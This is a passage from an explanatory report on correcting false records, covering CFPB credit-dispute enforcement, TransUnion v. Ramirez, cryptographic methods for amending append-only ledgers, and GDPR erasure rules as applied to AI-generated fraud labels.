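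### What happened when enforcement weakened

The CFPB also takes complaints and forwards each one to the company concerned, which must answer within 60 days and report whether it gave the consumer any relief, such as a corrected file. A complaint is separate from a dispute under the FCRA, but a person may submit both about the same error.

ProPublica analysed the published complaint data up to 23 February 2026 and found that, under the Biden administration, the share of complaints that the bureaus resolved in the consumer's favour had risen to about ten times its 2020 level. In February 2025 the Trump administration's new head of the CFPB stopped nearly all of its work. Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

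Equifax's rate did not fall in the same way. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it had agreed to a binding order to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process. According to the order (CFPB, 2025), Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, and its flawed procedures had harmed millions of people since at least October 2017. The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in 2024 but never brought it.

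The comparison suggests that companies correct more when someone can punish them for not doing so. But it covers only three companies, and Equifax's order did not specifically mention the complaints system. TransUnion attributes its decline to a new process for complaints from third parties. Experian's true rate may be higher than 1%, because companies report their own outcomes and sometimes choose the wrong category. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) found that the most common such error was choosing "closed with explanation" for a complaint in which the consumer did get relief.

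The CFPB said in 2026 that the three bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. It could still be true that Experian gave relief in only 1% of its cases. The agency received about 5.1 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2025, and 1% of all of them would be only 51,000, so Equifax and TransUnion must have provided nearly all of the relief. Whether a person got an error corrected depended heavily on which company held the file. ProPublica found that when someone in Texas complained about a fraudulent account, Equifax provided relief and the other two did not.

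The CFPB dropped six enforcement actions with credit-reporting claims but kept the one against Experian, according to the law firm Goodwin's review *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Individuals have also sued more often. Federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

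### Mass filing

The bureaus reply that genuine disputes are getting lost among false ones. Consumers submitted 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting to the CFPB in 2025, up from more than 150,000 in 2019. The number of people who complained is smaller, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session. The industry and the CFPB blame much of the growth on credit repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, and on social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. The CFPB also says that AI agents now let people flood the system with repetitive submissions.

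The rule on unverifiable data makes it worthwhile to file disputes in bulk. Suppose a credit repair company disputes the same ten accurate late payments every month, and the furnisher has a 5% chance of missing the deadline on each dispute. After a year, each entry has a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, chance of having been deleted, so on average four or five of the ten will be gone. The bureau may reject repeated disputes as frivolous, and the furnisher can certify that a deleted entry is accurate and have it restored, but both take work, and even answering a dispute properly can take several minutes when the letter was almost free to send.

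It is much less clear how many filings are abusive. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One nationwide bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of these returns. Consumers use the same form to send complaints to all three bureaus, so the bureaus probably receive similar ones. Either two of them overlook a lot of fraud or the other one suspects too many people. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee found earlier that the bureaus' methods for spotting third-party filers were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns. Sheppard's postcard could be an example.

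The credit bureaus differ widely in how often they confirm that a consumer had already tried to resolve a problem with them. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers January 2024 to June 2025, found that about 90% of consumers said they had. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded the consumers' own. Some consumers surely misremember or lie, but that would not explain such a large gap between companies. The report also found that the bureaus had sent some nearly identical answers to more than 1,000 people each, and that all three took more than 50 days on average to respond in the most recent months.

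These disagreements matter because the CFPB now tells consumers to dispute an error with the bureau before complaining to the agency. ProPublica reports that the CFPB added notices with this instruction early in 2026, a week after the industry's lobbying group wrote to it. The agency had earlier said that companies could not reliably check whether a consumer had disputed the error first. It is also considering letting the bureaus send back complaints from people who have not. If it did, and the bureaus used the records behind the report's figures, TransUnion could return about 70% of these complaints and Experian almost none.

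PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports a wider set of changes, announced on 24 June. Users must verify an e-mail address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their role. A new manual for companies defines each type of outcome, because companies had been using the categories differently. Verifying identity makes it harder to file in someone else's name but does not reject any complaint for its content, so it is less risky for people like Sheppard than a filter based on guesses about who is genuine.

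On 14 August the CFPB also stopped publishing complainants' own accounts, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) reports. The agency said the accounts were one-sided, unverified and damaging to companies' reputations. It moved those already published to an online reading room. *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how journalists and investigators used the accounts to find patterns. The National Consumer Law Center made a similar objection in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*.

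The CFPB is right that complaints are a biased sample and can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they can reveal types of error that nobody thought to look for, such as a debt that reappears under a new name. ProPublica's analysis used the outcomes that companies reported, not the complaint narratives, so similar analyses remain possible while the agency publishes those outcomes.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

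The credit-reporting case closest to Ana's concerned a label rather than a debt. In 2002 TransUnion began selling an extra service that checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list, and American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on it. The software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, so it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list.

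In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion carried an alert that his name matched one in the OFAC database. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, and the copy it sent did not mention the alert. A separate letter then told him his name was a potential match, but did not explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer, and TransUnion later removed the alert.

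He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received the same kind of letter between January and July 2011. A jury found that TransUnion had failed to take reasonable care to ensure accuracy and had sent people defective information about their files and rights. It awarded each member of the group about $7,300, or more than $60 million, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the group could not sue for damages in federal court. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports to potential creditors for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people during the seven months at issue. The Court held that those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm comparable to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not shown it to a creditor in that time. Justice Kavanaugh, for the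 majority, compared this to someone writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send out the alert later was not enough for damages, because it had not come true and these people had not shown that worrying about it had harmed them. Only Ramirez could sue over the defective letters.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over their own file, and that a violation of that right was enough to sue. He also thought the risk was real, since creditors had received alerts on nearly a quarter of the group within seven months. TransUnion had lost an earlier case about the same product and responded mainly by requiring an exact match of first and last names and calling the alerts "potential" matches, but it still did not compare birth dates. The word "potential" did not help Ramirez at the dealership,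 just as "probable" might not help Ana with a staffing agency.

The ruling separates the error from the harm, which makes sense for compensation but gives companies little reason to fix a file early. A company can keep thousands of false labels on file and face damages in federal court only for those that someone has read. A person could in theory ask a court to order a correction to prevent future harm, but many courts have held that the FCRA doesn't let individuals seek such orders. The Austrian judgment that a credit score alone does not entitle someone to an explanation leaves a similar gap.

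The Supreme Court could separate the two groups because TransUnion knew whose reports it had sent out. Many permanent records would not provide that evidence. The Dutch tax authority did not log who viewed its list, and nobody can log every reader of a public blockchain. Someone falsely labeled in such a record might have suffered the harm the Court required and be unable to prove it. The ruling also did not settle whether writing a label to a ledger like Ana's, which eleven other companies hold, already counts as disclosing it, or whether disclosure happens only when one of them looks it up. Copies held by twelve companies are hard to compare to one desk drawer, but for each of the 1,853, a creditor had actually asked for a report.

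### What carries over to AI verdicts

A deadline and a rule that unverifiable entries must be deleted would help people with false AI verdicts, as long as the law defines verification. Otherwise, the payment company would run its classifier on Ana's payments again, get 72% again, and report the fraud label as verified. The company would be parroting its own classifier, as credit bureaus parrot furnishers. A useful rule would require the company to check the label against evidence that its classifier had not produced, such as the coach firm's invoice, and to explain in writing how it had weighed that evidence.

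Credit files are easier to verify than verdicts. A document can usually settle whether Carla signed the card agreement, for example. The FCRA's procedure covers items of information in a file, which normally don't include a score that software calculates from those items when a lender asks for it. In 2022 a coding error at Equifax sent lenders wrong scores for three weeks, and the company agreed to settle a resulting class action for $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Equifax maintained that the underlying reports were unaffected. If so, a consumer who checked every entry would have found nothing to dispute. A classifier error is much more like the Equifax error than like a mistake about Carla's debt, so a procedure for disputing facts would miss it.

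In theory, a credit bureau should be a good judge of a dispute, because it didn't produce the data and can delete them without admitting a mistake. The allegations against Experian suggest that this independence helps little if the bureau simply asks the company that supplied the data whether it was right. A ledger like Ana's lacks even this independence, because each company writes its own verdicts directly.

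Reinsertion is likely to be a bigger problem for AI verdicts than for debts. A debt usually comes back because somebody sells it, but a classifier that screens every account each month could bring back Ana's label without anyone deciding to, since the same thirty payments would still look suspicious. To prevent this, the issuer would have to keep a list of cleared cases and check whether each new label is based on the same events as one of them, not just whether it matches the earlier label. Other companies would need the list too, because their classifiers might flag the same payments independently, much as a debt buyer reports an old debt under its own name.

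Deletion can also harm the people the rule is meant to help. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and would not restore it. Although he had made payments for a decade, lenders told him his credit history was too short. In a record that holds only accusations, like Ana's ledger, a missing entry would rarely hurt anyone this way. But if a record also holds favourable verdicts, such as the scores of AI agents on Ethereum, deleting whatever nobody can verify could erase an honest owner's reputation, and a competitor could use mass filing to cause this.

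Expiry works without a complaint, a reviewer or a cooperative furnisher, and mass filers gain nothing from it. But a seven-year limit lets many errors build up. In the invented screening system that leaves 9,154 wrong labels uncorrected each year, the total would level off at 64,078 under a seven-year limit and 18,308 under a two-year limit. The American rule is also easier to adapt to a blockchain than deletion, because it restricts only what a bureau may report. The software that answers a lender's query could leave out any label older than the limit, while the entry stayed in the block.

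## How can an append-only record be corrected?

An old label hidden from lenders stays in the ledger, and any of the twelve companies can still read it in its own copy. Six methods go further than hiding the label, ranging from adding a second entry to replacing the first one on every computer. Most work only if the companies chose them before writing the entry.

### Cancelling entries

The simplest method is to append a cancelling entry. If the payment company appends "Ana cleared" to the toy ledger as entry 4, a lender's software has to find every entry about Ana and act on the latest. It also has to check that the same company signed both the original entry and the cancelling one, because otherwise a real thief could append an entry clearing himself.

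*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules of this kind for a public repository of test results for more than 22,000 AI models. The maintainers never overwrite an accepted record, because other researchers build analyses on these records and nobody could reproduce those analyses if a contributor quietly edited a result.

| Problem | What the maintainers do |
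|---|---|
| A small mistake, such as a mistyped model name | Add a corrected record, and make the old and new records point to each other |
| A record that someone submitted by mistake or took from a faulty source | Mark it "retracted", with a brief reason |
| A disagreement that the details in the record cannot settle | Mark it "disputed", link to the discussion and invite a new record |

The rules for corrections and retractions are still a proposal, because nobody had disputed a contribution when Batzner and colleagues wrote them. In their worked example of a dispute, an AI agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with outdated software. The maintainers keep the result, mark it as disputed and ask the developers for a new one, without deciding who is right. They can stay neutral because two different results for one model may both be legitimate. LLaMA 65B, for example,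 scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A "disputed" mark would help Ana while the payment company investigates, but only one answer about whether she passed on stolen money can be right, so someone must eventually decide.

A hash chain also can't copy the first rule exactly. The maintainers write a pointer onto the old record, but in a hash chain that would break the link to the next entry, so only the new entry can point to the old one. A lender who finds entry 1 won't know that entry 4 exists unless the ledger also has an index of current statuses outside the hashed text. Ethereum's reputation contract similarly flags a revoked score without deleting it.

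Anyone who reads the ledger afterwards still learns that the company suspected Ana, when, and how long it took to change its mind. They can learn more from the cancelling entry, for example if the company explains there that the payments were for a school trip. Ana depends on the company to write the entry and on each lender to look for it. If the company refuses, goes bankrupt or loses its signing key, nobody can cancel the label, unless the ledger's rules name a substitute signer such as a court or a regulator.

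### Off-chain storage with a hash

With off-chain storage, the payment company could keep the text "Ana probable fraud" in its own database from the start and write only the text's hash to the ledger. A lender asks the company for the text, calculates its hash and compares it with the one on the ledger. If they match, the company has not changed the text since March. The company can erase the label by deleting the text, and the chain still verifies because the hash stays on the ledger.

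A plain hash does not protect Ana. Nobody can calculate the text from the hash, but anyone can guess the text, hash the guess and compare the two. If the ledger holds the hash of a nine-digit identity number, there are only a billion possibilities, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in one second. If the company hashes the number together with one of two labels and a date from the past ten years, there are 7,300 times as many possibilities, and the search takes about two hours. Someone who already knows Ana's number needs at most 7,300 guesses to find out whether she is in the ledger and which label the company gave her. The strength of SHA-256 does not prevent this, because there are few enough possible texts to try them all.

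The company can prevent this by hashing the text together with a secret random key that it keeps off the ledger. A key of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. A *salt*, a random number that the company mixes into the text, gives the same protection only if it is long and secret. If the ledger stores the salt beside the hash, the one-second search still works, though the attacker must repeat it for each person.

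Once the company has deleted both the text and the key, nobody can test a guess about what the entry said, even if they strongly suspect it was about Ana. If the company deleted only the text, anyone with the key could still test guesses. Each entry also needs its own key, because deleting a shared key would make other people's entries impossible to check. The EDPB explains that what remains of an entry in such cases has lost its meaning and serves only to verify the rest of the chain. To correct Ana's label instead of erasing it, the company would add the keyed hash of a new text as a new entry, then delete the old text and key.

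Checking a keyed hash spreads the secret, though, because every lender that wants to verify the label needs the text and the key, and could keep both. Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017) make a related objection in *Redactable Blockchain*, a proposal for blockchains that an authorised party can edit. They point out that anyone with the original record can use a stored hash to show that the record was in the chain. This is a risk for Ana if a lender has kept a copy, but if she has one herself, she could prove in court that the company had labelled her, even after it had deleted everything.

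The chain also cannot guarantee that the text will be there when someone needs it. If the company loses its database, or deletes the text to hide a mistake, and Ana has no copy, only an unexplained number remains. Some information also stays visible on the ledger, such as which company wrote the entry and on what date. Lenders also need a way to find the entry about a particular customer. If the ledger lists Ana's account number in plain text beside the hash, and companies write to the ledger only when they suspect fraud, the entry reveals that a company suspected her even though the text is hashed.

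### Cryptographic commitments

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The company fixes a value and publishes a number that reveals nothing about it. The company can later prove what the value was, but it cannot swap in a different one.

A toy version, a miniature of what cryptographers call a Pedersen commitment, uses remainders after division by 23 ("mod 23") and two public numbers, 2 and 8. Let the message *m* be 5 for "probable fraud" and 2 for "cleared". The company picks a random number *r* from 0 to 10 and publishes

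h = 2^m × 8^r mod 23.

For "probable fraud", coded as 5, with *r* = 4, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and 8⁴ is 4,096, which leaves 2. The ledger entry is therefore 9 × 2 = 18. To prove what the entry means, the company gives a lender the 5 and the 4, and the lender repeats the calculation.

An outsider who sees only the 18 learns nothing from it, because every possible message has exactly one *r* that produces 18.

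| Message *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* that gives 18 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

If the company deletes the 5 and the 4, the 18 is equally consistent with "probable fraud" and "cleared", and no future computer can determine which verdict was recorded. Cryptographers call such a scheme *perfectly hiding*. A keyed hash is weaker, because it keeps the verdict secret only as long as nobody finds a flaw in the hash function or a way to search through the keys.

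The weak point of this commitment is its guarantee that the company cannot later claim a different verdict. The public number 8 is 2³, and anyone who knows the exponent 3 can calculate the whole table. The company could then open the 18 as *m* = 2 with *r* = 5 and maintain that it had cleared Ana from the beginning. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 3 by trial. Real schemes use numbers so large that the search should be infeasible, and their designers have to choose the second public number so that nobody knows the exponent. If someone found a quick way to calculate such exponents, the deleted labels would stay secret, but no company could prove what it had committed to, and Ana would lose her evidence against the company.

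A commitment otherwise has the same limits as a keyed hash. The issuer and the date stay visible, a lender who has seen the 5 and the 4 may keep them, and Ana has to trust the company to delete its copy. The company must also choose a new *r* every time. If it always used 4, everyone with Ana's label would have an 18 in the ledger, and opening one of those entries would reveal the label in all of them.

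### Encryption and destruction of the key

The payment company could instead encrypt the label, write it to the ledger, and give the key to the members who may read it. Lenders then don't depend on the company's database, because the label is in their own copies of the ledger. To erase the label, everyone destroys their copy of the key, which leaves an unreadable string in the block.

The length of the encrypted string can still reveal something about the verdict, because many ciphers produce output about as long as the input. "Probable fraud" has 14 characters and "cleared" has seven, so the company has to pad every label to the same length before encrypting it. As with the other methods, the date and the issuer remain visible.

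Nobody can prove that they have destroyed a key, since a backup may exist. If each of the twelve companies independently has a 95% chance of having deleted every copy, the chance that all of them have is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Giving the key to fewer companies raises this chance but makes the ledger less useful as a shared warning.

Destroying every copy of the key protects the label only until the cipher is broken, because the encrypted string still contains the label. A commitment whose opening values are gone, by contrast, fits every label equally well. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually fail to protect data that a blockchain keeps indefinitely, and advises controllers to plan in advance for replacing a broken algorithm. Mascelli and Rodden (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, describe how an attacker can copy a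 ledger today and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. They found few ways to protect data that are already in such a ledger.

The waiting time may be shorter than ledger designers assumed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. A ledger that moves to the new standards can protect its future entries, but the old ones remain under the old cipher in every copy that anyone has kept.

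Designers can unknowingly make this problem worse by storing encrypted keys on the chain. A common arrangement encrypts each label with a fast cipher, using a key that the writer and readers share, and then encrypts that key with each reader's public key. If the company stores the encrypted keys in the block too, destroying the original key does little to protect the label once someone breaks the public-key method. The attacker can decrypt the key from the chain and read the label, even though the fast cipher is still sound. Public-key methods are also the most vulnerable to quantum computers.

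### Chameleon hashes

A *chameleon hash* lets the holder of a secret key, called a trapdoor, replace an entry without changing its fingerprint. For everyone else it behaves like an ordinary hash. Ateniese and colleagues proposed using it to link blocks, and compare it to a padlock on each link of the chain, which the key-holder can open to replace a block and then lock again. They tested this in a modified version of the Bitcoin software and found that it added little computing work.

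The arithmetic is that of the commitment, except that someone now knows the secret exponent on purpose. The fingerprint is

h = g^(m + xr) mod 23,

where *g* is 2 and the secret *x* is 3. Exponents count modulo 11, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the powers of 2 repeat after every eleven steps. The ledger stores the message 5, "probable fraud", with *r* = 4. The exponent is 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, or 6 modulo 11, and 2⁶ is 64, which leaves 18.

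Now the key-holder wants to change the entry to 2, "cleared". Keeping *r* = 4 would give an exponent of 2 + 12 = 14, which reduces to 3, and a fingerprint of 8, so the next block would no longer match. To bring the exponent back to 17, the key-holder solves 2 + 3*r* = 17 and gets *r* = 5. The pair (2, 5) has the same fingerprint, 18, as the pair (5, 4), so every company can replace the old pair with the new one without changing the rest of the chain.

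But anyone who kept the old block now has both pairs. The two exponents are equal modulo 11, so 5 + 4*x* = 2 + 5*x*, which gives the key, *x* = 3. Anyone who works this out can clear a real thief or change Ana's entry back to "probable fraud" without changing any fingerprint. On a blockchain, every participant receives both the old version and the new one, so a single correction reveals the key to all of them.

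Stronger versions add fresh randomness to each replacement. In one that Ateniese and colleagues use as an example, an entry carries two numbers, *r* and *s*. To replace a message, the key-holder picks a new random number *k* and publishes

s′ = k − e × x,

where *e* is an ordinary hash of the new message and the new *r*. Observers know *s*′ and *e* but neither *k* nor *x*, and one equation cannot settle two unknowns. Each later replacement adds another equation and another unknown *k*. Finding *k* from the other published numbers is as hard as finding *x* itself. They also give a general method for converting ordinary chameleon hashes into ones whose replacements anyone may safely see.

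Cryptographers distinguish four levels of protection, according to Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues (2025) in *Redactable Blockchains*. The differences matter for a ledger that reuses the same few labels. The right-hand column assumes that each entry contains only a label.

| Level | What nobody can do without the key | What the guarantee does not exclude after Ana's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Replace an entry, as long as nobody has seen a replacement | Anyone rewriting any entry |
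| Enhanced | Replace an entry whose fingerprint has never had a replacement | Someone changing Ana's entry again |
| Standard | Use a message that has never been part of a replacement | Someone changing a thief's entry to "cleared", because Ana's correction involved that message |
| Full | Use a message that has never been part of a replacement for that particular fingerprint | Someone restoring Ana's old label from an old copy |

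Software therefore has to keep track of versions even at the highest level. Calandra and colleagues warn that an attacker could reintroduce an old, invalid entry to overwrite the current one.

The key-holder could rewrite anyone's history, so designers try to divide the power. Three companies could split the secret key 3 into the shares 6, 9 and 10, which add up to 25, or 3 modulo 11. Any two of the shares reveal nothing about the key. The companies can calculate a replacement together without any of them seeing the whole key. If Ana's ledger worked this way with twelve shares, she would need the agreement of all twelve companies, including the one that accused her. If one company lost its share, nobody could correct anything again. Letting any seven companies make a correction avoids that, but then seven companies can also conspire. According to Calandra and colleagues, many such schemes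 give no way of proving afterwards who misused the power.

Others have tried to limit the key-holder's power to rewrite entry by entry. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes a version with a second, one-time trapdoor. Whoever writes the entry creates this trapdoor and decides whether to hand it over, and the main key-holder cannot rewrite the entry without it. This protects writers from having their entries rewritten without their consent, but it would also let the payment company block Ana's correction by withholding the trapdoor. In another version, the writer attaches a rule about who may edit the entry, and only people who meet it can decrypt the trapdoor. *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (2022) points out that someone who has obtained the trapdoor once in that scheme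 can use it repeatedly, and that nobody can take it back.

In the original design, once a block is replaced, the chain looks to a newcomer as if the block had always said "cleared". That helps Ana when she applies for a loan, but it also lets a key-holder who sides with the payment company destroy her evidence. A later prototype, which Ateniese and colleagues developed with the consulting firm Accenture, leaves a permanent "scar" that shows which blocks were altered. A lender could then see that the entry had changed but not what it used to say.

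Because both versions of Ana's entry have the fingerprint 18, a company that misses her correction also keeps a copy that contains "probable fraud" and still verifies. Any of the twelve companies can also keep the old version deliberately. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) concludes that a chameleon hash guarantees no privacy, because any participant can copy an entry before applying the change. Ateniese and colleagues accept that nobody can remove information from a widely distributed database, but argue that an honest participant can at least delete its old copy, keep a working chain and pass an inspection, which an ordinary blockchain doesn't allow.

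*A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public Blockchain Systems* (2022) cites critics who say that designers also have to choose a chameleon hash before the network starts. A chameleon hash therefore can't be used to correct entries that are already in an ordinary chain.

### Changing the software on every computer

The people who run a blockchain's computers can also agree to change their copies. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, tested this in 2024 by trying to erase one user from a small network it had set up. The network ran version 1.13.15 of geth, the official Ethereum program, and let only approved computers write blocks. These were two virtual machines on a single Windows computer. Before attempting the erasure, the testers created several user accounts and two simple smart contracts and recorded 19 transactions.

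The account's address was in the list of transactions, the smart contracts' stored data, the receipts that the software keeps for each transaction, and the tables of account balances. The chain did not contain the address for payments the user had sent, but anyone could calculate it from the digital signature. The AEPD worked on a copy of the database, replaced every occurrence of the address with a row of a's, and overwrote part of each signature. It then built a new version of the software that contained the altered data.

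The two machines installed the new version and began to put a marker in each block they wrote. When a majority of the last five blocks carried the marker, both machines overwrote their databases at the same moment. Engineers call such a change a *hard fork*, because computers with the old software can no longer take part. Afterward, a program for browsing the chain could display only 14 of the 19 transactions, because it could no longer decode the five that involved the user. The account's balance showed as zero, as it would for an account that had never existed.

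The method did not repair the hashes. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that redoing five years of blocks on a network like Bitcoin would take about another five years at the same computing power. The AEPD avoided this work because an Ethereum computer does not constantly recheck old blocks. Anyone who does recalculate the hashes of the altered blocks will find a mismatch, and they have to trust the new software that it came from a lawful erasure and not a forgery. They can also see where the gaps are, and someone with an old copy can look up the same places and read the missing address. The raw data still include whatever the testers did not overwrite, such as the amounts.

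The network was also very easy to govern, because one person handled all the management tasks and only two machines had to agree. On a real network, every operator would have to install the new version of the software and purge its backups and temporary copies. The test also assumed that users would move their money out of an account before asking for its erasure. The AEPD calls the project a laboratory test, not a product, and notes that the official Ethereum program dropped support for the project's method of writing blocks in the next version.

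Erasing entries is much harder on public blockchains. The AEPD suggests collecting erasure requests and carrying them out together every month, or every three months in complex cases, to meet the GDPR's time limits. This would mean four to twelve hard forks a year. Ethereum has had one to three a year, about twenty in its first decade, and its developers negotiate each one in public. Nobody can order thousands of independent operators to install an update. After a thief took about $40 million worth of ether from an investment fund called the DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum community adopted software that reversed the theft. A minority refused and continued the old chain, which still exists as Ethereum Classic and still records the theft. Any group of operators that rejects an erasure can preserve the entry in the same way.

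Some designs have built-in rules that let participants vote on each deletion instead of negotiating a new version of the software. Calandra and colleagues report that these votes can take hundreds of blocks or several days on open networks. In another design, each operator deletes the data only from its own computer, and other operators may keep their copies.

Ana's ledger is much closer to the Spanish test than to Ethereum, because twelve known companies run it and can require each other by contract to install an update. Her existing entry is plain text in an ordinary hash chain, so only two of the six methods can still change anything about it. The table shows what each method would have meant for her if the companies had prepared for it.

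| Method | Possible for her existing entry? | What a reader of the ledger can still learn | Whom Ana has to trust | How it could fail her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling entry | Yes | Everything, including the old label and the date of its withdrawal | The payment company to write it, and each lender to read it | A lender's software stops at "probable fraud" |
| Off-chain text with a keyed hash | No | That the company wrote something on that date | The company, and every lender that checked the label, to delete the text and the key | A lender keeps both, or the company deletes her evidence and she has no copy |
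| Commitment | No | The same, and no computer can ever recover the label from the number alone | The company and the same lenders to delete the label and the random number | Someone finds the secret exponent, and the company claims that it always called her "cleared" |
| Encryption and destruction of the key | No | The same, and possibly the length of the label | All twelve companies to destroy the key | One backup survives, or someone breaks the cipher |
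| Chameleon hash | No | Only "cleared", unless the design leaves a scar | Whoever holds the key or its shares | A company keeps the old version, which still verifies |
| Software change on all twelve computers | Yes | A gap where her account number used to be, and hashes that do not match | The companies to install the update and purge their backups | One company refuses, or somebody compares the gap with an old copy |

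## When must a wrong verdict be erased instead of marked as wrong?

The twelve companies can still correct Ana's entry by adding a new entry that cancels it or by overwriting it in every copy. Adding an entry costs almost nothing, so the companies will prefer it. Whether Ana can insist on overwriting depends mainly on Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure.

### Article 17 and its exceptions

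Article 17 requires a controller to erase personal data in six situations.

| The controller must erase the data if | Does this fit Ana's label? |
|---|---|
| it no longer needs them for its purpose | Yes, once the company accepts that there was no fraud, because the label then warns lenders about nothing |
| the person withdraws the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground | No, the company never asked for her consent |
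| the person objects and it has no overriding reason to continue | Probably, if the company relies on its interest in preventing fraud |
| it processed the data unlawfully | Perhaps, if it had no legal ground for telling a staffing agency about a suspicion |
| EU or national law requires erasure | Only if a specific law covers fraud ledgers |
| an online service collected them from a child on the basis of consent | No |

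Inaccuracy is not one of the six situations that require erasure. Article 5 requires controllers to erase or rectify inaccurate data but does not say which, so Ana has to show that her label also fits one of the six. An objection is a promising route because Article 21 then requires the company, not Ana, to show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, which will be hard given the coach firm's invoice.

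If the company processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them even if nobody asks. BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, relied on a March 2024 CJEU judgment for this when it ordered a company to delete scans of people's eyes.

Article 17 also has exceptions. A controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archives, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. The legal obligation exception partly helps the payment company. The EDPB notes that EU rules against money laundering require financial firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves. The company may therefore have to keep its record of the thirty payments, but that duty does not require it to show a fraud label to eleven other companies.

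BayLDA holds that the exception for legal claims covers only data closely linked to a specific procedure, so a company can't use it to keep every withdrawn label in case somebody sues.

Even a true entry may have to be erased. German courts publish a notice online when a bankrupt person is released from remaining debts, and delete it after six months. The credit bureau SCHUFA copied these notices and kept them for three years. PwC's *EuGH DSGVO steht zwei Datenverarbeitungspraktiken von Auskunfteien entgegen* discusses the resulting cases, in which the CJEU held in December 2023 that a private bureau may not keep such data longer than the public register does. The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, which they can't do if lenders still see the bankruptcy. Ben could make a similar argument for erasing a fraud label that was correct in March, when a thief controlled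 his account.

### What the European regulators require of blockchains

The GDPR has no special rule for blockchains. The European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026. They do not bind courts, but the national regulators who enforce the GDPR wrote them together. The Board starts from the principle that people have the same rights whatever technology a controller chooses, and that a controller cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data. The controller must plan for rectification and erasure before it writes anything to the chain.

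A cancelling entry is sometimes enough to rectify false data. In other cases, rectification requires erasure, and the controller must then treat the data as it would after an erasure request. The guidelines do not explain how to tell these cases apart, but the purpose test that the CJEU applied to the Hungarian asylum register offers a way. A ledger of bank transfers exists to document what happened, so a reader who sees a transfer and its reversal has an accurate picture. Ana's ledger exists to warn lenders about people, and lenders can still be put off by an accusation that stays visible after it is withdrawn. Under that test, a cancelling entry corrects the transfer but may not correct Ana's label.

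To meet an erasure request, the controller has to make the data anonymous. This means deleting everything outside the chain that would let someone connect the remaining entry with a person, using means they are reasonably likely to use. This fails if the block itself identifies the person. The Board warns that compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain" if the designers didn't plan for deletion. It recommends other technology for controllers who don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

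Recording an automated decision on a ledger also doesn't remove the right to contest it. Suppose a lender's smart contract looks up Ana's account, finds the label and refuses the loan. If Article 22 covers the refusal, the lender must offer her a human reviewer and a chance to contest it, even though the contract has already run and the refusal is recorded in a block.

The Board also assesses several of the technical methods from the previous section.

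| What the controller does | The Board's position |
|---|---|
| Writes the label in plain text | Strongly discourages it, except where the purpose justifies public data for the whole life of the chain and a formal risk assessment supports this |
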